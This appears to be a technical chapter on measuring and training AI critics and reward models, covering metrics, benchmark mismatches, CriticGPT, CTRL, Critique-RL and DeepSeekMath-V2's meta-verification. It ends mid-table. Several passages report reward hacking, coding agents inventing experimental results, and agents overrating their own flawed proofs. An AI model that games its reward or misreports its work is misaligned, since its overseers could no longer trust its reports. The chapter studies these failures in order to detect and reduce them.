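Rank correlation compares whole orderings and runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Kendall's version is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so the critic above scores 0.6. Spearman's version uses the squared differences between the two sets of ranks, so it penalises a critic more for putting the best answer last than for swapping two neighbours.

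The builder should calculate these figures within each prompt and then average them. Suppose the observer scores two answers to an easy question 8 and 9, and two answers to a hard question 2 and 3. The critic scores the easy question's answers 9 and 8, and the hard question's answers 3 and 2. Spearman's correlation over all four answers is a fairly high 0.6, because the critic, like the observer, scores the easy question's answers higher. But it ranks the two answers to each question in the wrong order. An algorithm such as GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, so it would train the agent towards the worse answer for both questions.

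A critic is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the observer agrees with it. If it gives each of a group of summaries an 80% chance of being sound, the observer should accept about 80% of them. A reward model's scores are not probabilities, but the Bradley-Terry model, the usual basis for training one, converts the gap between two scores into a probability. When one output scores d points more than another, the predicted chance that the observer prefers it is 1/(1 + e^−d), which is 73% for a gap of 1 and 95% for a gap of 3. The builder can group pairs of outputs by the size of the gap and check whether the observer prefers the higher-scoring output about as often as predicted.

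A critic that scores equally good answers very differently can teach the agent arbitrary habits. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". It tests whether every correct answer scores above every incorrect one, and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A reward model that scored "red" far above "green" would train the agent to answer "red" every time, with no benefit to the observer.

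When the critic gives yes-or-no verdicts, the builder needs two error rates. The rate of missed flaws is the share of flawed outputs that the critic passes, and the rate of invented flaws is the share of sound outputs that it faults. Subtracting both from 1 gives Youden's index, J, which Rad and colleagues used.

A single agreement figure can hide a large difference between these rates. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to check 888 AI-written proofs that mathematicians had already assessed. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly rejected only 3.6% of the valid proofs but passed 62.1% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, wrongly rejected 21.1% and passed 26.7%. If 90% of an agent's proofs were valid and these rates held, Claude Opus 4.8 would agree with the mathematicians 91% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 78%. But Claude Opus 4.8 would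 pass more than twice as many invalid proofs, and a loop would reward all of them. Both models would probably do better on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues kept plausible ones on which an automatic checker had been inconsistent.

The same study also suggests a way to miss fewer flaws at the risk of rejecting more valid proofs. Its checker examines each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. Each additional check can catch a flaw the others missed, but it can also wrongly reject a valid proof.

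### The same critic when flaws become rare

How far the agent can trust a complaint depends on how many outputs are flawed as well as on the two error rates. Suppose a critic catches 90% of flawed outputs and wrongly faults 10% of sound ones. If 300 of 1,000 summaries are flawed, it faults 270 of those and 70 of the 700 sound ones, so 270 of its 340 complaints, or 79%, are right. The table repeats the calculation for a better agent.

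| Flawed outputs in 1,000 | Correct complaints | False complaints | Complaints that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 30 | 27 | 97 | 22% |

The critic is the same in all three rows and agrees with the observer on 90% of outputs in each. It becomes less useful because the agent has improved. In the last row, a critic that never complained would agree with the observer on 97% of outputs, so it would score higher on agreement despite giving no feedback.

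How much this harms the loop depends on what the agent does with a complaint. If it revises every output the critic faults, then in the last row it reworks 97 sound summaries to fix 27 flawed ones, and it may spoil some of the sound ones. A loop that uses the verdicts only as rewards is harmed less, because J is 0.8 in every row and the critic is still far more likely to fault a flawed output than a sound one. Even then, if the false complaints share a cause, such as an unusual but correct way of reporting a result, the agent will learn to avoid whatever triggers them.

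If only 3% of outputs are flawed, the critic would have to wrongly fault about 0.7% of sound outputs, instead of 10%, to be right in 79% of its complaints. A builder should therefore work out this figure for both the agent they have and the one they hope to end up with. The result may be optimistic, since it assumes the critic's error rates stay the same, and a better agent may make different mistakes that are harder to catch.

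### Why an accurate critic can teach slowly

Low variance in a critic's scores slows training, even when the critic is perfectly accurate. Suppose the agent writes two answers equally often. One critic scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both critics have perfect pairwise accuracy. Basic reinforcement learning changes an answer's probability in proportion to the distance between its score and the average. That distance is 0.5 with the first critic and 0.01 with the second, so each training step with the second critic has a fiftieth of the effect.

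Low variance makes the slope that training follows almost flat. Razin and colleagues show that the slope also changes slowly, so it stays nearly flat for a long time instead of steepening after a few steps.

They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with the five reward models described above and a sixth, which they made by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing their order. With all scores on a common scale, the sixth had a variance of 0.111, while the others ranged from 0.314 to 0.630. The sixth was perfectly accurate, but it raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. The true reward had a variance of 0.256, and for the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did.

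After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the agent's own outputs. The negative correlation is not a general finding, because the comparison covered very few reward models, including one that Razin and colleagues had designed to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy becomes more important as training continues, because with an imperfect reward model the true reward levels off sooner and may then fall. In a second experiment, which used four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own score the most, but the model was too inaccurate for the true reward to follow.

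A builder can measure the variance of a critic's scores without any verdicts from the observer. The agent writes several answers to each prompt, the critic scores them, and the builder looks for prompts on which the scores hardly differ. When comparing two critics, the builder must first put their scores on the same scale, since multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100. GRPO rescales the scores within each prompt's group of answers, which should partly offset low variance but also magnifies noise in nearly equal scores. Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory also hold for GRPO.

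### What benchmark scores predict

Many builders choose a reward model from a public ranking instead of training one. These rankings mostly measure accuracy on a fixed set of prompts and answers. For most of the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2, for example, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four.

Such scores are a good guide when the critic only selects among finished answers, because selection requires only a correct ranking. Malik and colleagues had a language model write 16 answers to each of a range of test questions and let 113 reward models each choose the best one. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

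The scores were much less useful for predicting the results of training. When Malik and colleagues trained one agent with 17 reward models, low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results. But reward models that scored anywhere between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good agents, as long as they suited the agent. Some with high scores hardly improved the agent because they had started from a different base model or had learned from different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks. They advise builders to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own agent, instead of using the finished reward model.

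Other researchers have reported similar mismatches. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of reasoning models, found that a reward model with a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily produce a better chat model, and that its vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. An agent trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, whereas answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

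Two critics with nearly the same benchmark scores can have opposite effects on the agents they train. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two critics, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They then trained a copy of the same agent on each critic's verdicts. The reward rose steadily for both agents. The agent trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, programming and conversation, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

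Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the judges' written reasons. In one example, a person is upset about a presentation that went badly, and a judge must choose between a sympathetic reply and a clinical one. The judge correctly picks the sympathetic reply, but the reason it gives is that the reply uses a bulleted list. An agent trained on such verdicts could learn to write lists. On one benchmark, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that did not match the reference explanation, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. The other two benchmarks showed similar gaps.

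When Lai and colleagues counted a verdict as correct only if the reason was also right, the correlation between benchmark scores and training results rose from 0.22–0.38 to 0.92–0.96. These figures come from a handful of judges, several of which the researchers had trained to do well on this measure. One model, Gemini-3-Pro, both wrote the reference explanations and decided whether the judges' reasons matched them, although the researchers checked its decisions against human ones. A judge's written reason may also differ from what produced its verdict. Still, the observer can easily copy the method on a small scale by reading the critic's reasons for a few dozen correct verdicts.

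Reading the critic's reasons is essential if the agent will use the critique to revise its work. In the proof-checking study, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% when Kong and colleagues also required its explanation to match the mathematicians' analysis. About a quarter of its correct rejections would therefore have given the agent a wrong or incomplete explanation of what to fix.

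### What the critic can see

The builder also has to decide what evidence to show the critic. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three AI coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code, do computer science research and write papers on it. Each agent worked on 13 topics three times, which produced 117 papers in total. An automated reviewer developed at Stanford then scored the papers on the 0-to-10 scale used by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

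The automated reviewer gave accepted ICLR papers an average of 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34, a gap of only 0.25 points, while human reviewers had scored the two groups 1.52 points apart. Judged on their manuscripts alone, Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45 from the automated reviewer. That score falls between the two averages and looks impressive, but it should be treated with caution because the gap is so narrow. When Zhang and colleagues read the automated reviews and classed each as favourable or unfavourable, they found that it had favoured 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones. If the conference's decisions are the observer's metric, the automated reviewer missed 52% of the flawed papers and faulted 24% of the sound ones.

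Zhang and colleagues then gave three AI reviewers the code, logs and result files along with each manuscript. Average scores fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code, 0.42 for Codex and 0.86 for Kimi Code, and Claude Code's lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 points to 0.09. The manuscript reviewer had scored Kimi Code's papers 0.20 points higher on topics that needed graphics processors than on other topics, but the reviewers with the files scored them 0.50 points lower than its papers on other topics. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents can write more polished papers in these well-established fields, although the experiments are harder to run correctly.

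The scores alone do not prove that access to the files caused the drop, because the two kinds of review also used different reviewers and instructions. A direct check by people is stronger evidence. They found results or settings that did not match the files in 77% of Kimi Code's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 5% of Codex's. A critic that reads only the manuscript cannot tell an invented number from a measured one if both are plausible. A loop that relied on such a critic would reward an agent for making up results, which takes much less work than running the experiments.

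Reading the files is not always enough either. *FactReview* (2026) points out that finding an error can require running the code, and describes an AI reviewer that does so before writing its review. The reviewer also checks that its experiment matches the conditions stated in the paper's claim. These steps make each assessment slower, so a builder might reserve them for outputs that would otherwise earn a high reward.

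If the observer, like the critic, reads only the manuscript, both will accept the invented results and the test will show excellent agreement. The people who supply the observer's verdicts therefore need access to the evidence that the metric refers to, even if the critic will have to work without it.

### What the critic is inclined to say

A critic with all the relevant evidence may still lean towards approval or rejection. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SoundnessBench*, where twelve language models judged 1,099 research proposals too favourably. The proposals came from ICLR papers with the results removed, and each model had to say whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. Based on the conference reviewers' scores, 458 proposals were unsound and 641 were sound.

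With ordinary instructions, the models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals on average, but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. LLaMA-3.3-70B approved 99.4% of the sound proposals and 98.0% of the unsound ones. If a loop used this model's verdicts as rewards, nearly every proposal would get the same reward and the agent would learn almost nothing.

Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. Approval of unsound proposals fell to 19.9%, but approval of sound ones fell to 36.2%, and more than half of all rejections were now of sound proposals. Youden's index went from 0.18 to 0.16. On average, the stricter instructions made the models reject more often without making them better at distinguishing sound proposals from unsound ones. The effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6's index rose from 0.25 to 0.39, while GPT-5.4, the best of the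 twelve under the ordinary instructions, rejected every proposal under the strict ones.

The conference reviewers had read the complete papers, so their labels may partly reflect the results as well as the plans. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to assess 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The models approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound, almost the same as the 65.3% they approved among those the conference labels marked unsound in the same subset. The test left out proposals with middling scores, which are presumably harder for a critic to judge, so in that respect it was easier than real use.

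The models could detect obviously bad methods. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments plainly did not fit the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate dropped from 77% to 1%. A builder who tested a critic only with obvious, planted mistakes would therefore greatly overestimate it. The test set should contain flaws that the agent actually produces.

Because a change of wording can alter the error rates so much, the builder should test the critic with the exact instructions it will have in the loop, and test it again whenever those instructions change. If the critic gives a score, the builder can use the observer's verdicts to choose the cut-off for approval. Ho and colleagues tried this with ScholarEval, a system that looks up related research before it scores a proposal. It approved nearly everything at cut-offs from 5 to 7, and at 8 it approved 73.3% of the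 sound proposals and 65.7% of the unsound ones. If a critic separates good work from bad this weakly at every cut-off, the builder needs to replace it or give it better evidence.

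## Training a critic to write critiques that help

A critic can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, so rewarding correct verdicts does not ensure useful critiques. Researchers have therefore based the reward on people's opinions of the critique, the quality of the revision that follows it, or a separate check on whether the flaws listed in it are real.

### What makes a critique useful

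A critique is useful if it describes a real flaw that matters to the observer, shows where the flaw is, and leads to a better output when the agent acts on it.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that meets all four. A user asked for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's path started with those characters. The critic pointed out that a file in "/safedir_old" would also pass this check, and it recommended a function that compares the paths properly.

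A critique can also be true but trivial. In the proof-checking study by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It often treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. A complaint that a proof skips a routine step may be accurate, but a mathematician would not reject the proof for it.

A persuasive critique can be false. Suppose a summary correctly reports that a drug cut the risk of stroke by 12%, and the critic objects that the trial found 21%. The objection is specific and concerns something important, so a reader without the trial report would probably accept it. An agent that follows it adds an error to the summary. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warn in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that people may be unable to tell a misleading critique of a good output from a good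 critique of a poor one.

A false critique can even lead to an improvement, so a better revision does not prove that the critique was right. The objection about strokes, for example, may prompt the agent to reread the summary and notice a real mistake elsewhere.

Many critiques mix good and bad points. McAleese and colleagues compare a critique that describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim with one that raises only two minor quibbles. The first is arguably more useful. They therefore asked raters separate questions about each critique: whether it missed a serious problem, whether it caught a particular known bug, whether it contained an invented bug or a nitpick, and how helpful it was overall. A builder who records only the overall rating cannot tell whether a critic has improved by finding more flaws or by inventing fewer.

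### Rewarding critiques that people prefer

Early work relied on human judgments. At OpenAI, Saunders and colleagues trained models to imitate human-written critiques of short summaries, then tested whether the models' critiques helped other people find flaws. When a summary contained a deliberately hidden flaw, reviewers found it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them.

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model can put into words all the flaws it can detect. They compared three abilities:

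- Generation is the average quality of a single answer.
- Discrimination is the quality of the better-looking of two answers, where the model chooses the one it considers less likely to be flawed.
- Critiquing is the quality of the answer chosen from two by means of critiques. The model criticises both, a person judges how serious the flaws are, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins.

If a model selects better answers by discrimination than by critiquing, it can detect flaws that its critiques do not express. Saunders and colleagues found this gap for summaries and a logic puzzle, but the opposite for addition and reading comprehension. The gap for summaries did not narrow in larger models. Part of it may not come from knowledge that the model leaves out of its critiques, since a model could recognise a careless writer's style and guess that the summary contains a mistake without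 knowing what it is.

McAleese and colleagues moved to computer programs and trained their critic with reinforcement learning. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The contractors then ranked several critiques of each altered program. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used its scores to train the critic. The inserted bugs gave the contractors something definite to look for, and critics trained without data from these altered programs performed much worse.

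The resulting critic, CriticGPT, found more bugs than contractors paid to review code. On programs with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But critiques that made more claims both caught more real bugs and contained more invented ones. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues had the critic write 28 critiques and chose the one with the highest total score, which was the reward model's score plus a bonus for each passage criticised. For example, if one critique has a reward score of 2.0 and criticises two passages, and a second has a reward score of 1.4 and criticises five, a bonus of 0.1 per passage favours the first by 2.2 to 1.9. A bonus of 0.3 favours the second by 2.9 to 2.6.

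The researchers did not know which bonus would produce the best agent, because finding out would have required a separate round of data collection and training for each setting. CriticGPT still invented problems far more often than people did. When contractors edited its critiques, the teams of contractor and critic invented fewer problems than the critic alone and caught a similar number of bugs.

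This reward's main weakness is that it depends on what raters can check. If a critique makes an obscure claim about a software library, a rater who does not know the library may reward it for sounding expert. In the summary experiments, people agreed only about 75% of the time when comparing two critiques. A reward model trained on such comparisons can learn both what is true and what convinces raters.

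Both projects aimed to help people assess a model's work, so a person could still reject a bad critique. Because a closed loop lacks that protection, later researchers looked for rewards that a program or model could compute for every critique. They tested the revised output or trained a meta-critic to check the flaws that the critique named.

### Rewarding the revision

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes CTRL, a method that rewards a critic when the agent's revised program passes its tests. Each critique contains an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". The critic and the agent started as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open programming model, but training changed only the critic.

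Xie and colleagues trained the critic in two stages. In the first, they had a model write critiques using the results of running each program, then trained the critic to produce the same critiques without seeing the results. In the second, which used reinforcement learning, the critic wrote several critiques of the same program, and the agent wrote one revision for each. A critique received a reward of 1 if its revision passed every test and 0 otherwise. GRPO then made the successful critiques more probable.

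The table shows how one round of revision changed the results on CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems. All figures are percentages of the whole set.

| Feedback to the agent | Solved | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original programs) | 7.88 | – | – |
| Raw test results | 8.97 | 2.42 | 1.33 |
| Critique from the untrained model | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
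| CTRL after imitation only | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| CTRL after reinforcement learning | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |

After imitation training, the critic helped the agent repair more programs but also led it to break nearly as many correct ones. Reinforcement learning eliminated most of these new errors. With five rounds of critique and revision, the agent solved 16.24% of the problems, about twice its original rate.

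The gain was smaller on LiveCodeBench, a collection of more recent programming problems, where one round raised the share solved from 30.54% to 33.21%. The trained critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger model that it had not trained with, on CodeContests. But on LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did better with critiques from the untrained critic (35.36%) than from the trained one (33.39%). A builder who changes the agent should therefore test the critic again.

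This reward is noisy because it also depends on how well the agent carries out the repair. A good critique earns 0 if the agent makes a new mistake, while a false one can earn 1 if the agent fixes the program anyway. Comparing several critiques of the same program reduces the noise but does not remove it.

The critic may also learn to exploit biases in how revisions are scored. Suppose a judge gives longer summaries higher scores. A critic that always tells the agent to add more context will earn high rewards, regardless of what is wrong with the summary. The agent may then learn the judge's bias from the critiques as well as from its own rewards. Xie and colleagues do not report this failure, and their use of tests makes it less likely, but nothing in the reward prevents it. They did find one side effect on LiveCodeBench, where the share of programs that ran out of time rose from 10.54%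 to 16.61%, which they attribute to more thorough solutions. The pass rate still improved, but an observer who cares about speed would need to measure it separately.

Rewarding only the revision can also make a critic request too few changes or too many. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed both failures in experiments with school mathematics problems. One reward gave 1 whenever the revised answer was right. The critic trained with it learned to leave answers alone, so the agent rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one but did not get much better at correcting wrong answers. Another reward gave 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 otherwise. The critic trained with this reward prompted more corrections but did little to stop the agent from changing right answers to wrong ones.

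For example, suppose an agent gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and the critic cannot tell which are which. If the critic approves everything, 70 answers stay right. If it demands changes to everything, say 42 of the right answers stay right and 9 of the wrong ones become right, for a total of 51. Under the simple reward, approving everything earns 70 points and demanding changes earns 51. Under the correction reward, approving everything earns 14 points (70 × 0.2), while demanding changes earns 17.4 (42 × 0.2 + 9), even though it leaves 19 fewer right answers.

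*Critique-RL* trains the critic to recognise right and wrong answers before rewarding it for helpful suggestions. In the first stage, a critique earns a reward of 1 if its verdict on the original answer is correct. The second stage keeps this reward, adds another if the revised answer is correct, and penalises the critic for moving far from its first-stage behaviour. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Xi and colleagues report gains of 9.02% on the kinds of task used in training and 5.70% on other tasks. The critic needs an answer key only during training.

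A revision reward should also exclude improvements that the agent would have made without a critique. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions with and without feedback on 1,000 naturally occurring cases. A large model resolved the issue in 70% of cases without feedback and 89% with it, while a small model resolved 26% without and 53% with. If a critic for the large model received a reward of 1 for every successful revision, most of its rewards would be for repairs the model could have made on its own. A builder can correct for this by having the agent also revise without the critique and rewarding the critic only for the difference. ECHO, a method for updating the critic as the agent improves, also rewards critiques by the gain they bring.

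### Checking whether the flaws are real

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a meta-critic to check critiques directly. DeepSeek developed the system to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which Lean cannot check. A trained verifier writes an analysis of each proof's problems and scores the proof. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof gets 0.

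To train the verifier, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. If the verifier's answer followed the required format, its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the mathematician's. For a proof the mathematician scored 0, a score of 0 from the verifier earned a reward of 1, and a score of 0.5 earned 0.5.

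This reward does not depend on the analysis. Suppose the third step of a proof divides by a number that could be zero, and the mathematician gives the proof 0. A verifier that also gives it 0 earns a reward of 1, whether it finds this error or overlooks it and invents one in the fifth step. Reinforcement learning therefore does not favour the true explanation, and a verifier can earn high rewards by judging from general signs that a proof is poor and adding a plausible complaint. An agent that relied on the invented complaint would rewrite a sound step and leave the faulty division in place.

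Shao and colleagues addressed this with what they call meta-verification. Mathematicians read the verifier's analyses and gave each one 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the problems it named existed and justified its score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these ratings. The verifier then trained on a new reward:

reward = format × score accuracy × meta-verifier's rating

Because the terms multiply, a correct score cannot make up for an invented flaw. If the meta-verifier rates the analysis 0 because the fifth step is actually sound, the reward is 0. Reporting no problems in a flawed proof also lowers the reward, because giving that proof full marks reduces score accuracy.

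On proofs held out from training, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate. The training seems to have improved the analyses without improving the scores. However, the ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it. Mathematicians' ratings of analyses from before and after this training would be stronger evidence of whether the verifier invents fewer flaws.

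Meta-verification is promising because checking a named flaw is usually easier than finding one. Anyone who knows algebra can confirm that a given number might be zero, even if they missed the problem when reading the whole proof. Shao and colleagues also report that language models need less training data to learn meta-verification. The meta-verifier is still a proxy, as Schaul's argument about adding a second critic implies, but it is based on human ratings of actual critiques.

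### Rewarding honest self-assessment

The verifier's score also served as the reward for the agent that wrote the proofs. Shao and colleagues noticed that when they asked the agent to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore rewarded the agent for both parts of its response:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

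The verifier supplies the proof score. The self-assessment score is high if the agent's own score is close to the verifier's and the meta-verifier rates the agent's analysis highly. The table gives the reward for several cases, assuming that the output follows the required format and the meta-verifier gives the analysis full marks. In practice, an agent that misjudges its proof would probably receive a lower reward than the table shows.

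| Verifier's score for the proof | Agent's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

An agent that cannot solve a problem does better by admitting it than by claiming success. But an honest failure earns at most 0.24, so writing bad proofs and confessing to them is a poor strategy. The best strategy is to find and fix flaws before giving the final answer.

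The table also shows that the reward favours agreement with the verifier, which is the same as honesty only when the verifier is right. If the verifier wrongly gives a flawed proof full marks, an agent that claims success earns 1.00, while an agent that correctly calls the proof worthless earns at most 0.76.

After training, the agent could revise a proof repeatedly, using its own analysis as the critique, until it gave itself full marks or ran out of attempts. The average proof score rose as Shao and colleagues raised the limit on attempts to eight, although their own verifier gave the scores. Mathematicians provided independent evidence by grading the system's final proofs for competition problems. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. For these results,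 it started with 64 proofs per problem, analysed each proof 64 times and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. The whole system worked very well, but the grades can't be used to determine how much meta-verification contributed.

### Retraining the verifier on harder proofs

As the agent improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. At first, mathematicians labelled new proofs with help from the verifier's analyses. Shao and colleagues later automated the work as follows:

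1. The verifier analyses each proof several times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a problem, also several times. An analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If enough valid analyses give the proof the lowest score that any analysis gave it, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If no analysis reports a confirmed problem, the label is 1.
5. In unclear cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to a mathematician.

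Suppose the verifier analyses a proof eight times. Six analyses score it 1, and two score it 0 because of the same unproved claim. If the meta-verifier confirms both of the analyses that scored it 0, and the rule requires two confirmations, the proof's label is 0. The verifier can then learn to find a flaw it missed in six of eight attempts.

This procedure completely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks. The procedure can train the verifier to find flaws more consistently, but it cannot train it to find a flaw that every analysis misses. A proof with such a flaw receives the label 1, and the next verifier learns to accept the mistake. A builder who uses this procedure should therefore have people check some of the proofs that received full marks, as well as those in dispute.

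### Comparing critiques with an expert's analysis

Kong and colleagues (2026) used a meta-verification reward differently. Experts wrote full analyses of about 2,000 proofs, separating fatal errors from minor ones that the writer could easily repair. During training, a language model compared the verifier's analysis with the expert's and rewarded the verifier for reaching the right verdict, finding the same errors and giving sound reasons. This comparison is much easier than judging an analysis without an expert's to refer to, and the model agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. But the method requires an expert analysis of each training proof, whereas DeepSeek's meta-verifier can assess critiques of proofs that no expert has read.

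Kong and colleagues tested the verifier on 94 proofs they kept out of its training. The table gives the percentage of valid proofs the verifier accepted, the percentage of invalid proofs it rejected, and the harmonic mean of the two (balanced F1). Each row from the meta-verification reward onwards adds one change to the row above.

| Verifier | Valid accepted | Invalid rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
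| Before training | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Meta-verification reward | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| More expert-labelled proofs | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs as valid examples | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| Acceptance only if all eight checks pass | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |

The final verifier did better than GPT-5.5, which scored 70.6 on the same proofs. Replacing the verdict-only reward with the meta-verification reward accounts for only 2.6 points, which could be chance in such a small test. Most of the improvement came from training on repaired proofs. The extra expert-labelled proofs were mostly invalid and had made the verifier reject too often, so Kong and colleagues had models repair about 1,200 faulty proofs and added them as valid examples. A critic trained only on flawed outputs is likely to have the same problem.

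The table measures verdicts, so it does not show whether the meta-verification reward achieved its main purpose of improving the critiques. It does show that repeated checks usually agreed. If the eight checks were independent and each accepted 81.4% of valid proofs, all eight would accept only about 19% of them, but the actual figure was 79.4%. Running the same verifier eight times therefore rejects few additional valid proofs, but it also misses many consistent mistakes, and 15% of the invalid proofs still passed.

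### Whether the agent acts on a good critique

Even a true and detailed critique has no effect if the agent fails to use it. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2025) tested whether models use feedback under favourable conditions. One model attempted a problem, and a second model, which knew the correct answer and sometimes the full solution, explained what was wrong without revealing the answer. The first model could try again up to ten times and could see all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them.

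Detailed feedback helped considerably. With it, Llama-4-Maverick solved 73.3% of a set of competition mathematics problems, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback correctly. The best models fell 15–25% short on the competition problems and 3–8% short on difficult science questions.

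Jiang and colleagues then examined the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, never solved. Depending on the model and the test, they attributed 62.8% to 100% of these failures to the model not applying clear and accurate feedback, and at most 30.8% to poor feedback. Some of what they call resistance may be a lack of skill, since a model may accept that a step is wrong and still be unable to do the calculation correctly.

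It is unclear why models resist feedback. Models that were more confident in their first answers did not resist it more, and neither familiar subjects nor longer chains of reasoning explained the pattern. Different models got stuck on different questions. Jiang and colleagues improved accuracy somewhat by making a model generate 25 new answers, discarding any it had already tried and picking one of the rest, but accuracy still fell short of the target. They did not train the models to use feedback better, but they suggest this as the next step.

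These experiments used models from 2025, and newer ones may respond better. But even in the 2026 comparison, the large model left 11% of naturally occurring issues unresolved after feedback, and the small model left 47%. So when a revision fails, a builder needs to know whether the critique or the agent caused the failure. The builder can test this by giving the agent a few dozen critiques that the observer has written or approved. If the agent fixes 60% of its flawed outputs with those critiques and 55% with the critic's, further training of the critic can add little, and the builder should work on the agent's use of feedback instead.

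## How far an imperfect critic can be optimised

A critic can do well in every test before training and still mislead the agent later. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring outputs keeps both good outputs and ones the critic has overrated. If it selects more strictly, the overrated ones can make up most of what it keeps. A builder therefore needs to know how much an agent can be optimised against a critic before the critic's scores become misleading.

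This can happen without any attempt to deceive the critic. In experiments with programming problems, Reddy and Karmakar prompted a language model to write solutions that would fool a judge, but this did not raise the judge's scores. When they instead selected the honest solutions that the judge scored highest, they found gaps of 0.53 between the judge's scores and the results of running the code.

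### Picking the best of n outputs

In best-of-n sampling, the agent writes n outputs for a prompt and the critic picks the one it scores highest. This is the easiest kind of optimisation to analyse, because the agent does not change. A loop can then train the agent on the outputs the critic picked.

Suppose that the critic's score and the true score, meaning the observer's, are jointly Gaussian. Each then follows a bell curve, and the relationship between them is a straight line plus random scatter. If both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is r, then:

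true score = r × critic's score + √(1 − r²) × noise

The noise is independent of the critic's score. The critic picks by its own score alone, so the noise in the chosen output still averages zero. This leaves:

expected true score of the chosen output = r × expected maximum of the n critic scores

The expected maximum grows roughly as √(2 ln n), which is very slow. The table shows the result for r = 0.6.

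| n | Critic's score for the chosen output | Its true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
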